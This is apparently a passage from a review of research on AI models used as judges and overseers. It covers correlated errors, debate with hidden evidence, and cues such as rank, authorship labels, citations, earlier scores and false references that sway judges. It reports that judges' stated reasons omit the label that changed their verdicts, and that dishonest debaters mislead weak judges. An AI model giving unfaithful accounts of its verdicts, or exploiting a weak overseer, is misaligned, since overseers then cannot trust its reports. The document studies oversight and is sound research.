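A judge that performs better than chance can still be too unreliable to decide which revisions to keep. In a small follow-up with two or three runs per condition, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which revisions the optimizer kept. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC clearly above chance accepted no harmful revisions, but it rejected so many useful ones that the final score was 0.825, compared with 0.875 for accepting revisions at random. Judges whose AUC was not clearly above chance accepted harmful revisions, with false-accept rates of 0.33 on factual questions and 0.50 on mathematics.

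### How often models repeat each other's mistakes

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

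*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap, with models that got a question wrong picking the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so to get the ρ in the formula, we multiply them by the share of the proposer's errors on which the judge is also wrong. The table does this for a judge that gets 60% of the questions right when the proposer is right.

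| How often two wrong answers match | AUC if the judge is wrong on 40% of the proposer's errors | AUC if it is wrong on 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance, four options) | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 60% (Helm) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The match rate alone does moderate harm. The judge becomes useless when it also tends to fail on the same questions as the proposer, and there is good evidence that strong models do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At error rates of about 8%, this means that when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

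Low correlation is not enough reason to choose a judge, however. In the same study, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models, but the small models were right on just 66% of the pairs. By the same arithmetic, such a judge would still miss more than four in ten of a frontier model's errors and reject about a third of its right answers. The choice should depend on the difference between c and ρ, which a less similar judge improves only if ρ falls by more than c does.

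Some of the overlap comes from the questions, since models tend to pick the same wrong option when it is plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how plausible each wrong answer was from other models' choices and subtracted the agreement that this would produce. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, excess agreement remained. It was about half as large for pairs whose free-form writing had the least structure in common, measured by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. This may help an operator choose between candidate judges. But the raw overlap is the right figure for estimating ρ, because the judge endorses the wrong answer whether the shared error comes from the question or from similar training.

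Judges of very different design can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. On the classifier's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. An "error" here is a departure from human ratings on a scale, so some of the overlap may reflect rating conventions that the human raters knew but none of the judges had been told.

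A model judging its own answers is the extreme case. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even though nobody told them whose answer they were reading. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again did not help much, because the new answer repeated or was compatible with the old error in 79.0% of cases. If we take that figure as ρ, a judge that re-solves the question would have to reproduce more than 79% of the right answers to beat chance.

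### When checking is easier than solving

The model fails where a judge can test an answer without producing one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or evidence. They mention easy local checks that would let a judge do better than its own competence suggests: checking the units of a result, trying a boundary case, and following one step of a supplied proof. They did not test any of these checks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

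Someone who could not have solved an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. The program for finding the largest number is just as easy to test, provided the judge thinks of trying negative numbers or a critic suggests it. Tracing the program on 3, 9, 4 would take just as little work but would not reveal the bug.

The formula is useful as a baseline. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the visual puzzles alone. If wrong answers to those puzzles rarely match one another, a judge that solves them at that rate and has no other information could reach an AUC of at most about 0.56. A higher AUC on the same puzzles would show that the judge was getting information from another source, perhaps because testing a proposed answer against the puzzle's rules is easier than finding one.

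Images offer fewer such shortcuts, because confirming that a scan shows a fracture takes much the same looking as finding it. Jin and colleagues tried to create a smaller check. When a fresh attempt at the question gave a different answer from the accepted one, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image. Another copy of the model answered that question without seeing either candidate answer, and a fixed rule converted its observation into a verdict. The check was selective, overturning 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones, but it left about three quarters of the wrong acceptances in place.

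### Judges that lack the evidence

A judge may have the ability to check an answer but lack the evidence it needs. For example, a judge that has not read a story cannot work out what a character did by reasoning alone. Researchers have deliberately hidden texts from judges because this is an easy way to ensure that a judge has less information than the models it oversees.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave two debaters a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the text exactly. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' from 60% to 88%.

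The judge in that design did not have to take the debaters' word for what the story contained. It still had to trust that a quotation was not misleading, because a program that matches words cannot detect a contradiction in the next paragraph. The opposing debater could point out such a contradiction with a quotation of its own.

Those gains came partly from giving evidence to a judge that had none. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat answering directly when the text was hidden from the judge, but results on the other tasks were mixed. An operator whose judge can already read the whole task therefore shouldn't expect the improvements reported in the hidden-story experiments.

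Partial access to evidence can be worse than none. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to create three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated each question with access to the continent's description, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could not see the description, but it could ask another model, the oracle, whether the text supported an assertion, and the oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

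| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The researcher read the debates that the judges had decided correctly without questioning the oracle but incorrectly when they could question it. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors came from the oracle answering "no" when asked about a true statement by the honest side. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty without dispute. The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed" rather than "no". About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from asking about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and taking the oracle's confirmation as support for that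 side's whole argument.

The larger judge's rise from 1.9% to 8.8% over 318 debates is too big to be chance, but the smaller judge's first step from 18.6% to 21.4% could be. The zero in the last row comes from only 39 debates, so the true rate could be as high as 9%. Much of the larger judge's trouble came from a faulty oracle, which a better design might fix. The smaller judge's trouble is harder to fix from outside, because each answer it received was correct. Confirming one fact is weak evidence that an argument made of many facts is sound, particularly if the judge picked that fact because it was easy to ask about.

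### Choosing between research proposals

Some answers can't be checked because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet, such as whether a research proposal will lead to good research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and were given with strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

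Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the scores are too imprecise to rank the models against each other.

Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the models judging the proposals gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5's accuracy was 69%. A judge can check from the text alone whether a proposal fits its question, but not whether the experiment will work. A judge with few ways to check a proposal may put too much weight on whatever it can check.

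The labels are preferences and could be wrong about which research would succeed. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had no web search. More time and web access might raise both scores. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment by having models design experiments on AI research problems, see the results and design further ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline, using computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. The tasks differ in too many ways to credit the feedback alone, but a low score on *TASTE* doesn't mean that a model lacks every kind of research judgment.

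### Measuring a judge on a labelled sample

An operator can estimate c and ρ using a few hundred questions with known answers, drawn from the work the judge will do and answered by the proposer it will face. The judge solves each question without seeing the proposer's answer, with the same tools and length limit it will have when judging. Unfinished attempts count as failures. The operator then measures how often the judge's answer matches the proposer's. The match rate is c on the questions the proposer got right and ρ on those it got wrong.

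After that, the judge grades the same answers in the ordinary way. Suppose the proposer was right on 140 of 200 questions, with these results:

| | Proposer right (140) | Proposer wrong (60) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer matches | 98 (0.70) | 21 (0.35) | 0.35 |
| Judge endorses the proposer's answer | 133 (0.95) | 45 (0.75) | 0.20 |

The differences are values of Youden's J. A program that compared this judge's own answers with the proposer's would do better than the judge's verdicts. The judge can solve many of the questions, but it endorses most of the proposer's answers when it sees them, so deference is the likely problem and an instruction to check might help. If the J of its verdicts had been 0.60 instead, the judge would have been using information besides its own solutions, and the operator should find out what. It could be a quick check, or a surface feature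 such as length, which a proposer in training could learn to imitate.

The estimates are rough. With 21 matches among 60 wrong answers, the 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.24 to 0.48, so collecting extra wrong answers is worthwhile even if the proposer seldom makes them. If the operator collects both right and wrong answers to each question, they can also compare answers within a question, which removes the effect of difficulty. For programs, where two solutions rarely match word for word, the operator can run both on the same inputs and count how often they produce the same wrong output.

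Access to evidence needs its own test because a judge may receive a document and not use it. The operator can run the judge with the right document, with the wrong one and with none. When Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from another case, 66.4% of the wrong acceptances and 70.4% of the right ones stayed the same. Some of those verdicts may also have been correct for the new image, but a judge reading the image closely should have changed its verdict more often. If J is no higher with the right document than without it, the judge is not using the document, and supplying more of it is unlikely to help.

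Telling the judge to verify the answer won't help if c is close to ρ, no easy check exists, and the judge can't access the evidence. In that case, the operator needs a reference answer, a tool, a different judge, or a critic with known error rates.

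## Which cues make judges defer

A judge that could check an answer may instead base its verdict on a cue in its prompt, such as a note that an expert wrote the answer or a low score from an earlier judge. Researchers look for such cues by showing a model the same material with and without one. A cue has an effect if adding it changes verdicts more often than rerunning the prompt unchanged does.

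An expert's word can be good evidence, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake. In most of these experiments, the researchers attach the cue at random or equally often to good and bad answers, so it has no connection with quality, but they don't tell the model this in the prompt.

Only some of the experiments measured judges. In the others, models answered questions themselves or responded to claims. Those results suggest what might influence a judge, but a model may rely on a hint more when it has to produce an answer than when it judges an existing answer.

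| Cue | What the tested models did |
|---|---|
| Endorsement by a person of stated rank | Answered multiple-choice questions |
| Authorship label | Judged pairs of answers |
| Citation | Judged pairs of answers; responded to claims |
| Earlier judge's score or label | Judged single answers and messages |
| Majority opinion | Answered questions; judged single answers and pairs |
| Wrong reference answer | Judged single answers |

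None of the experiments varied what the user believed or wanted, so they measured deference to a source rather than sycophancy. The two are hard to separate completely, because a model given "A professor thinks the answer is B" may respond as if the prompt's writer agrees with the professor. Comparing sources of different rank avoids this problem. If "a professor" shifts the model's answers more than "a high-school student" does in the same sentence, the difference comes from the source's standing. To measure sycophancy, an experimenter could write "I think the answer is B" instead.

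### Endorsement by people of rising rank

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions about algebra, law and medicine. A line after each question stated which option someone thought was right. That person had one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. At every rank, the person endorsed the right option in one version of the question and a wrong option in another.

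The clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model got 54.3% right when no one endorsed an answer.

| Endorser | Accuracy, right option endorsed | Accuracy, wrong option endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

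Only the endorser's title changed between the rows, so rank affected the model's answers. The model's confidence also rose when a physician endorsed a wrong option. A first-year student's endorsement of the correct option lowered its accuracy by about 13 points, and two Gemma models lost 8 and 9 points in the same condition.

Rank mattered much less in algebra, where the same DeepSeek model gained 56 points when a high-school student endorsed the correct answer and 59 when a professor did, so nearly any correct hint would have helped about as much. Another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, scored 18 points higher on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option than when nobody endorsed anything. An extra sentence can evidently change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the endorsement, so comparisons between ranks are more trustworthy than comparisons with the no-endorsement baseline.

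The models also had little chance to check, because Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, without letting it write any working. Unaided, the models got 18% to 36% of the algebra questions right, while guessing among five options would give 20%. It is reasonable for a model to follow a professor on a problem it can't solve. The experiment therefore shows that models give weight to rank, but not that they give up answers they could have worked out. It also can't support the claim that reasoning models are as susceptible as others, because they weren't allowed to write out their reasoning before answering.

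Mammen and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by changing the model's internal activations. They recorded its activations on correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no mention of rank. They then subtracted the average difference between the two sets of activations while the model answered medical questions. When a physician endorsed a wrong option, subtracting the difference brought accuracy back towards its level without any endorsement. Adding the difference instead gave low-ranking endorsers more influence. The models therefore seem to represent an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways.

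The reported recovery covers only wrong endorsements, so the method is not yet a remedy. A model that ignored physicians would recover just as well, but it would lose the gain from correct endorsements, which was 38 points for the DeepSeek model.

### Labels saying who wrote an answer

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each compare 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Humans wrote all the texts, but the prompt labelled each one as the work of a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two labels in each pair and asked again.

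GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 62 pairs when it was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown", but in only 44 when the labels were swapped. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for each pair of labels.

| Labels swapped | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
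| Human and unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human and model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Model and unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, model, unknown. The evidence for the top of that ranking comes from one judge and one kind of text, and nobody compared "expert" with "human" directly. The differences lower in the ranking are small. If five verdicts out of 100 changed at random, all five would move in the same direction about 6% of the time, so no single difference of four or five points is convincing. The difference between "model" and "unknown" is still probably real, since all four comparisons of the two went the same way.

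The figures are net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out, and the labels may have changed more verdicts than the table shows. Labels can also convey recency as well as standing. Dating one explanation to 2025 and the other to 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points towards the newer one, more than the expert label did.

Newer judges seem less sensitive to at least one kind of authorship label. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two language model judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for bias. They compared how often a judge's verdict changed with a cue and how often it changed when the judge saw the same prompt twice, and called the judge biased if the cue changed clearly more than five extra verdicts in 100. One test named a famous model, such as GPT-5.6,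 as the author of the worse answer and an old one, such as Llama-2-7B, as the author of the better one. None of the five newer judges counted as biased on this test. However, the instructions told them to ignore the assistants' names, so the result does not show what they would do without being told.

### Citations, real and invented

The usual test for citations comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024). They added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to the worse of two answers and counted how often the judge's choice changed, since a judge that is swayed by citations will sometimes switch to the worse answer.

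Putting invented citations only on the worse answer doesn't reveal which judges mark answers down for having citations, because marking down the worse answer leaves the verdict correct. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also put invented citations on the better answer. Besides language model judges, they tested eight decision models, which are classifiers like Jev that write no reasoning. The decision models tended to reject whichever answer had the citation. The typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time with no citation, 81% when the worse answer had one, and 41% when the better answer had one.

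Citations on the better answer also changed the verdicts of the language model judges in the 2026 study often enough to count as a bias, which suggests that the judges penalize citations too. That might be sound judgment, since all the citations were fake and some were implausible. Testing real citations would settle the matter, but Lukassen and colleagues did not.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests the effect of real and invented citations on models responding to claims, not on judges. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears with a citation, real or invented, and without one. Seven models responded to the claims, and another model, which had the correct labels, marked the responses for errors.

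Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims for all seven models. The increase was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about 3 for DeepSeek V3.2. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims for six of the seven models.

The citations more likely made models suspicious than deferential, although Khurana and colleagues interpret this result as models giving way to authority. The citations supported the claims, so a model that deferred to them would have accepted more true claims and made fewer errors on them. Suspicion also fits the results for Llama, Claude and GPT on false claims, where their error rates fell by 7 to 14 points when the claim came with an invented citation. Error rates for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini rose by up to 5 points on false claims, as they would if the models deferred, but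 they also rose on true claims, which deference would not explain. Some of the errors may not concern the claims, because the marking model could not look up sources and may have marked a response down for what it said about a paper that does not exist.

Error rates were about the same whether the invented citation named a leading journal or an obscure one, and authors' surnames had no meaningful effect in the models tested on the full benchmark. The citation's format mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source tended to produce the most errors, while giving only an author and year produced the fewest in six of the seven models.

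### A score left by an earlier judge

When a system revises an answer several times, each new judge may see the score its predecessor gave. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 counted as acceptance. There were three conditions:

- The prompt contained no history.
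- The prompt described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described it as a revision and added an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. The table compares the last condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
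| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change in score, and the acceptance changes for the last two judges could be due to chance. Scores in reviews of code changed by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, stories and factual answers. Code may give a judge something more definite to check, but this is a guess, because there were only five texts of each type.

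The judges only sometimes moved towards the earlier score they saw. On one story, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.0 with no history, 4.8 when the story was called a "revision" and 4.36 when an earlier score was shown. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the score seems to have worked as a sign that the text had failed before. On one summary, though, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

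On the same summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision history. The size of the earlier score stopped mattering, but its presence still lowered the judge's score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The instruction worked better on a classification task from industry. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories after an older classifier had labelled them. The researchers took 219 messages that the classifier had got right and replaced its label with a wrong one, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the instruction, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label.

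Of the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. With the instruction, it corrected 29.7% and 22.5%, respectively. Seeing the wrong label still reduced corrections, but the instructed judge that saw it corrected about as many errors as the uninstructed judge that did not.

Following the old labels was less clearly unreasonable. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 working alone agreed with the human labels on about 215 of 441 messages, and the classifier agreed on 219. A judge with that record has no good reason to prefer its own label. Deference did so much harm here because every label the judge saw was wrong, whereas in ordinary use about half would have been right. Still, an operator who wants a second opinion should leave the first one out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend where the workflow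 allows it.

### Majority opinion

Judges increasingly evaluate systems in which several models discuss a question before one of them answers. Other models' opinions can affect the answer, the judge or both. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) measured the two effects separately.

Researchers asked four small open models a question, showed them six statements from "other people" and asked again. The statements stood in for other models' replies. When all six people endorsed the same wrong answer, average support for it in the models' answers rose from 14.2% to 32.6% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A text classifier estimated the level of support. Six correct statements lowered support for the wrong answer only from 14.2% to 9.0%. Attributing the same content to named people made the answers worse than repeating it six times without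 names did. Calling one of those people a team leader or department head made the answers slightly worse still.

Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate the same answer with and without the statements. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when given six correct statements and lower ones when given six wrong statements. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed on TruthfulQA but moved in the same direction as Mistral's on two other sets of questions.

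These directions do not show whether a judge deferred, because the analysis did not account for whether the rated answer agreed with the six statements. A judge that raises its ratings after six wrong statements might be deferring to them, since many of the answers had adopted the same mistake. Or it might be giving higher ratings to answers that resisted the mistake. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate ratings for answers that agree with the six statements and answers that disagree.

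Lukassen and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. Five of the eight decision models met their standard for bias, but none of the five language model judges from 2026 did. One of those language models, Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models that developers had built from it changed 26 and 27. The conversion made them more deferential, perhaps because of the retraining or the lack of a written explanation, but the experiment did not separate the two.

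Even a real majority of models may add little evidence beyond a single model's verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judge models carried about as much information as two independent ones and did not meaningfully beat its best member. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

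A standard formula for averaging correlated votes shows how this can happen. If every pair among n voters has a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. When r is about 0.44, nine voters are equivalent to two independent ones and six to about 1.9, so the last three add little. With the average correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, three frontier judges would be equivalent to about 1.4. A judge that reads six agreeing opinions from other models should therefore treat them as roughly two independent opinions.

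### When judges ignore a wrong reference answer

A correct reference answer makes a judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a reference, the four open judges in Guerra and colleagues' study gave known right answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and known wrong ones 2.3. With the reference in the prompt, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6.

*Judging Against the Reference* showed that many judges follow a wrong reference less readily than a correct one, which suggests that they don't simply defer to whatever looks authoritative. In one version of the experiment, with 13 judges, the false reference was a random answer of the same type from another question. It might, for example, name the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judges were supposed to mark answers by the reference they had, so they should have rejected the true answer and accepted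 the false one.

| Judge, science questions with a random false reference | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |

GPT-4o, in effect, accepted an answer only if it matched the reference and also seemed true. It usually rejected true answers that didn't match, which shows deference to the reference, but it also rejected false answers that did match. Llama-3.3-70B relied more on its own knowledge, accepting more than half of the true answers that didn't match the reference.

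The effect of a false reference depended largely on how strongly the judge held its own belief. When the false reference matched that belief, the judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. False references had less effect on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have firmly memorised. They caused more errors when they named a famous person than an obscure one. Plausible replacements caused fewer errors than random ones. GPT-4o accepted the false answer to 60.5% of the science questions when the reference was plausible, compared with 14.0% when it was random.

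Larger models were not reliably better at following the reference. When the reference was random, telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 49 to 34 percentage points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss slightly, from 22 to 18 points.

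These results are compatible with the physician's influence over the DeepSeek model. That model knew the answer to only about half of the medical questions, and the physician always endorsed one of the listed options. By contrast, a judge marking school science usually knows the answer, and a random reference may be absurd. The decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment also changed their verdicts more often when they were less confident. Across most cues, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

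By Bayes' rule, a cue should move an unsure judge more than a confident one, just as a critic's objection should. A cue that is four times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one lowers a judge's confidence from 60% to 27%, but from 95% only to 83%. The labels in the experiments were random, so the judges were wrong to treat them as evidence at all, and this mistake does the most damage when a judge has the least other evidence.

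A judge's confidence does not fully explain when it defers, since invented citations on the better answer changed even confident verdicts. Instructions may matter too, because the operator told the judge to use the reference as its standard, while an endorsement is only information. None of these experiments gave the same judge the same claim both as an expert's opinion and as a reference, which would show how much the claim's role matters.

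Whether an operator wants a judge to override its reference depends on which is more likely to be wrong. If a benchmark has careless labels, a judge that overrides the reference from memory can accept a correct answer that would otherwise be marked wrong. On questions about recent events, the judge's memory is more likely to be out of date than the reference.

### Whether judges mention the cue

Marioriyad and colleagues asked their judges for a brief reason with each verdict. None of the roughly 3,400 explanations mentioned the label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The expert label changed at least 18 of GPT-4o's 100 choices, so the explanations for those choices left out something that affected them. In most pairs, swapping the labels may have made no difference, in which case leaving them out was accurate. The prompt asked why one response was better,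 which may also have discouraged the judges from discussing anything outside the text.

Judges can be more open about other cues. Ye and colleagues describe examples in which a judge openly favoured answers for their citations, even though the citations were fake. *Judging Against the Reference* examined 50 cases in which GPT-4o followed a false reference under the ordinary prompt but stopped doing so when it had to reason first. In its reasoning in all 50 cases, the judge openly relied on its own knowledge over the reference. An explanation of the verdict has an obvious place for a citation, which is part of the answer, and for a reference, which is part of the marking instructions, but not for a label about the author.

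An explanation that mentions a cue is useful evidence that the judge noticed it, but a cue the explanation doesn't mention may still have affected the verdict. An operator can test for this by having the judge evaluate the same answers with the labels swapped or removed and counting how many verdicts change.

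## How models reconcile conflicting sources without checking them

A title, a label or an earlier score gives a judge information from outside the claim, but a source can also look credible because of how it describes its own evidence. Statistics are a good test of this because a reader can sometimes check them against other numbers in the same message. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave language models several conflicting sources, one of which reported impossible statistics. The models had to estimate a quantity, while a judge assesses an answer, but both must decide how much weight each source deserves.

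### Four sources and an impossible statistic

Each test was a workplace chat thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an in-house analyst gave figures for the same quantity. The model then had to give its best estimate. Depending on the version of the thread, the quantity was the share of customers a company keeps (for a venture capital firm), the revenue from each dollar of advertising, or the share of a county's residents who had an infection.

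The analyst's message took six forms. One gave only a figure. Three others also described a suitable method, with either no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. The last two described an unsuitable method in technical jargon.

| Version | Valid statistic | Impossible statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% | 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
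| Marketing | p = 0.006 | p = 0.00003 |
| Public health | Correlation of 0.71 | Correlation of 0.97 |

The venture capital flaw is visible from the message alone. The analyst reported that the company kept 75% of 2,400 accounts. The confidence interval, which shows how precise that figure is, should extend about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or 1.7 percentage points, on each side. An interval of 0.03 points on each side would require data on about eight million accounts.

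The other flaws require more knowledge. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The advertising experiment covered 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to divide them into two groups of seven. A permutation test, which compares the real division with all the others, therefore can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the public health version, the analyst compared virus levels in wastewater with clinical cases. Both measurements are noisy, which limits their correlation to about 0.75 by Pradhan and Goley's calculation.

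### How much the analyst moved the estimate

The Source Preference Index measures how far a model's estimate moves from the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (analyst's figure − consensus)

In one public health thread, the analyst reported that 10.5% of residents were infected, while the others said 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%, an average of 2.77%. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 8.5%. On an index where 0 means keeping to the others' average and 1 means adopting the analyst's figure, it scored (8.5 − 2.77) ÷ (10.5 − 2.77), or 0.74.

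The threads have no true answer, so the index measures influence, not accuracy. An intermediate value can be sensible. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.74 to the analyst being right and 0.26 to the consensus being right, the estimate that minimizes expected squared error has an index of 0.74.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average across six models, compared with giving only a figure. Unsuitable jargon had almost no effect, so sounding technical was not enough to raise the index. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.018, and mentioning the senior colleague's standing did not change it.

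The main result is that when an analyst used a suitable method, adding impossible statistics increased the model's trust in the analyst by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. A model that checked the statistics should have given the impossible ones no credit, or trusted the analyst less than if the analyst had reported none.

The versions included in this average differ greatly. Pradhan and Goley also measured how much the estimate changed when each source switched between a high and a low figure, and calculated the analyst's share of the total change. The table gives that share for the venture capital thread, averaged over different patterns of agreement.

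| Model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
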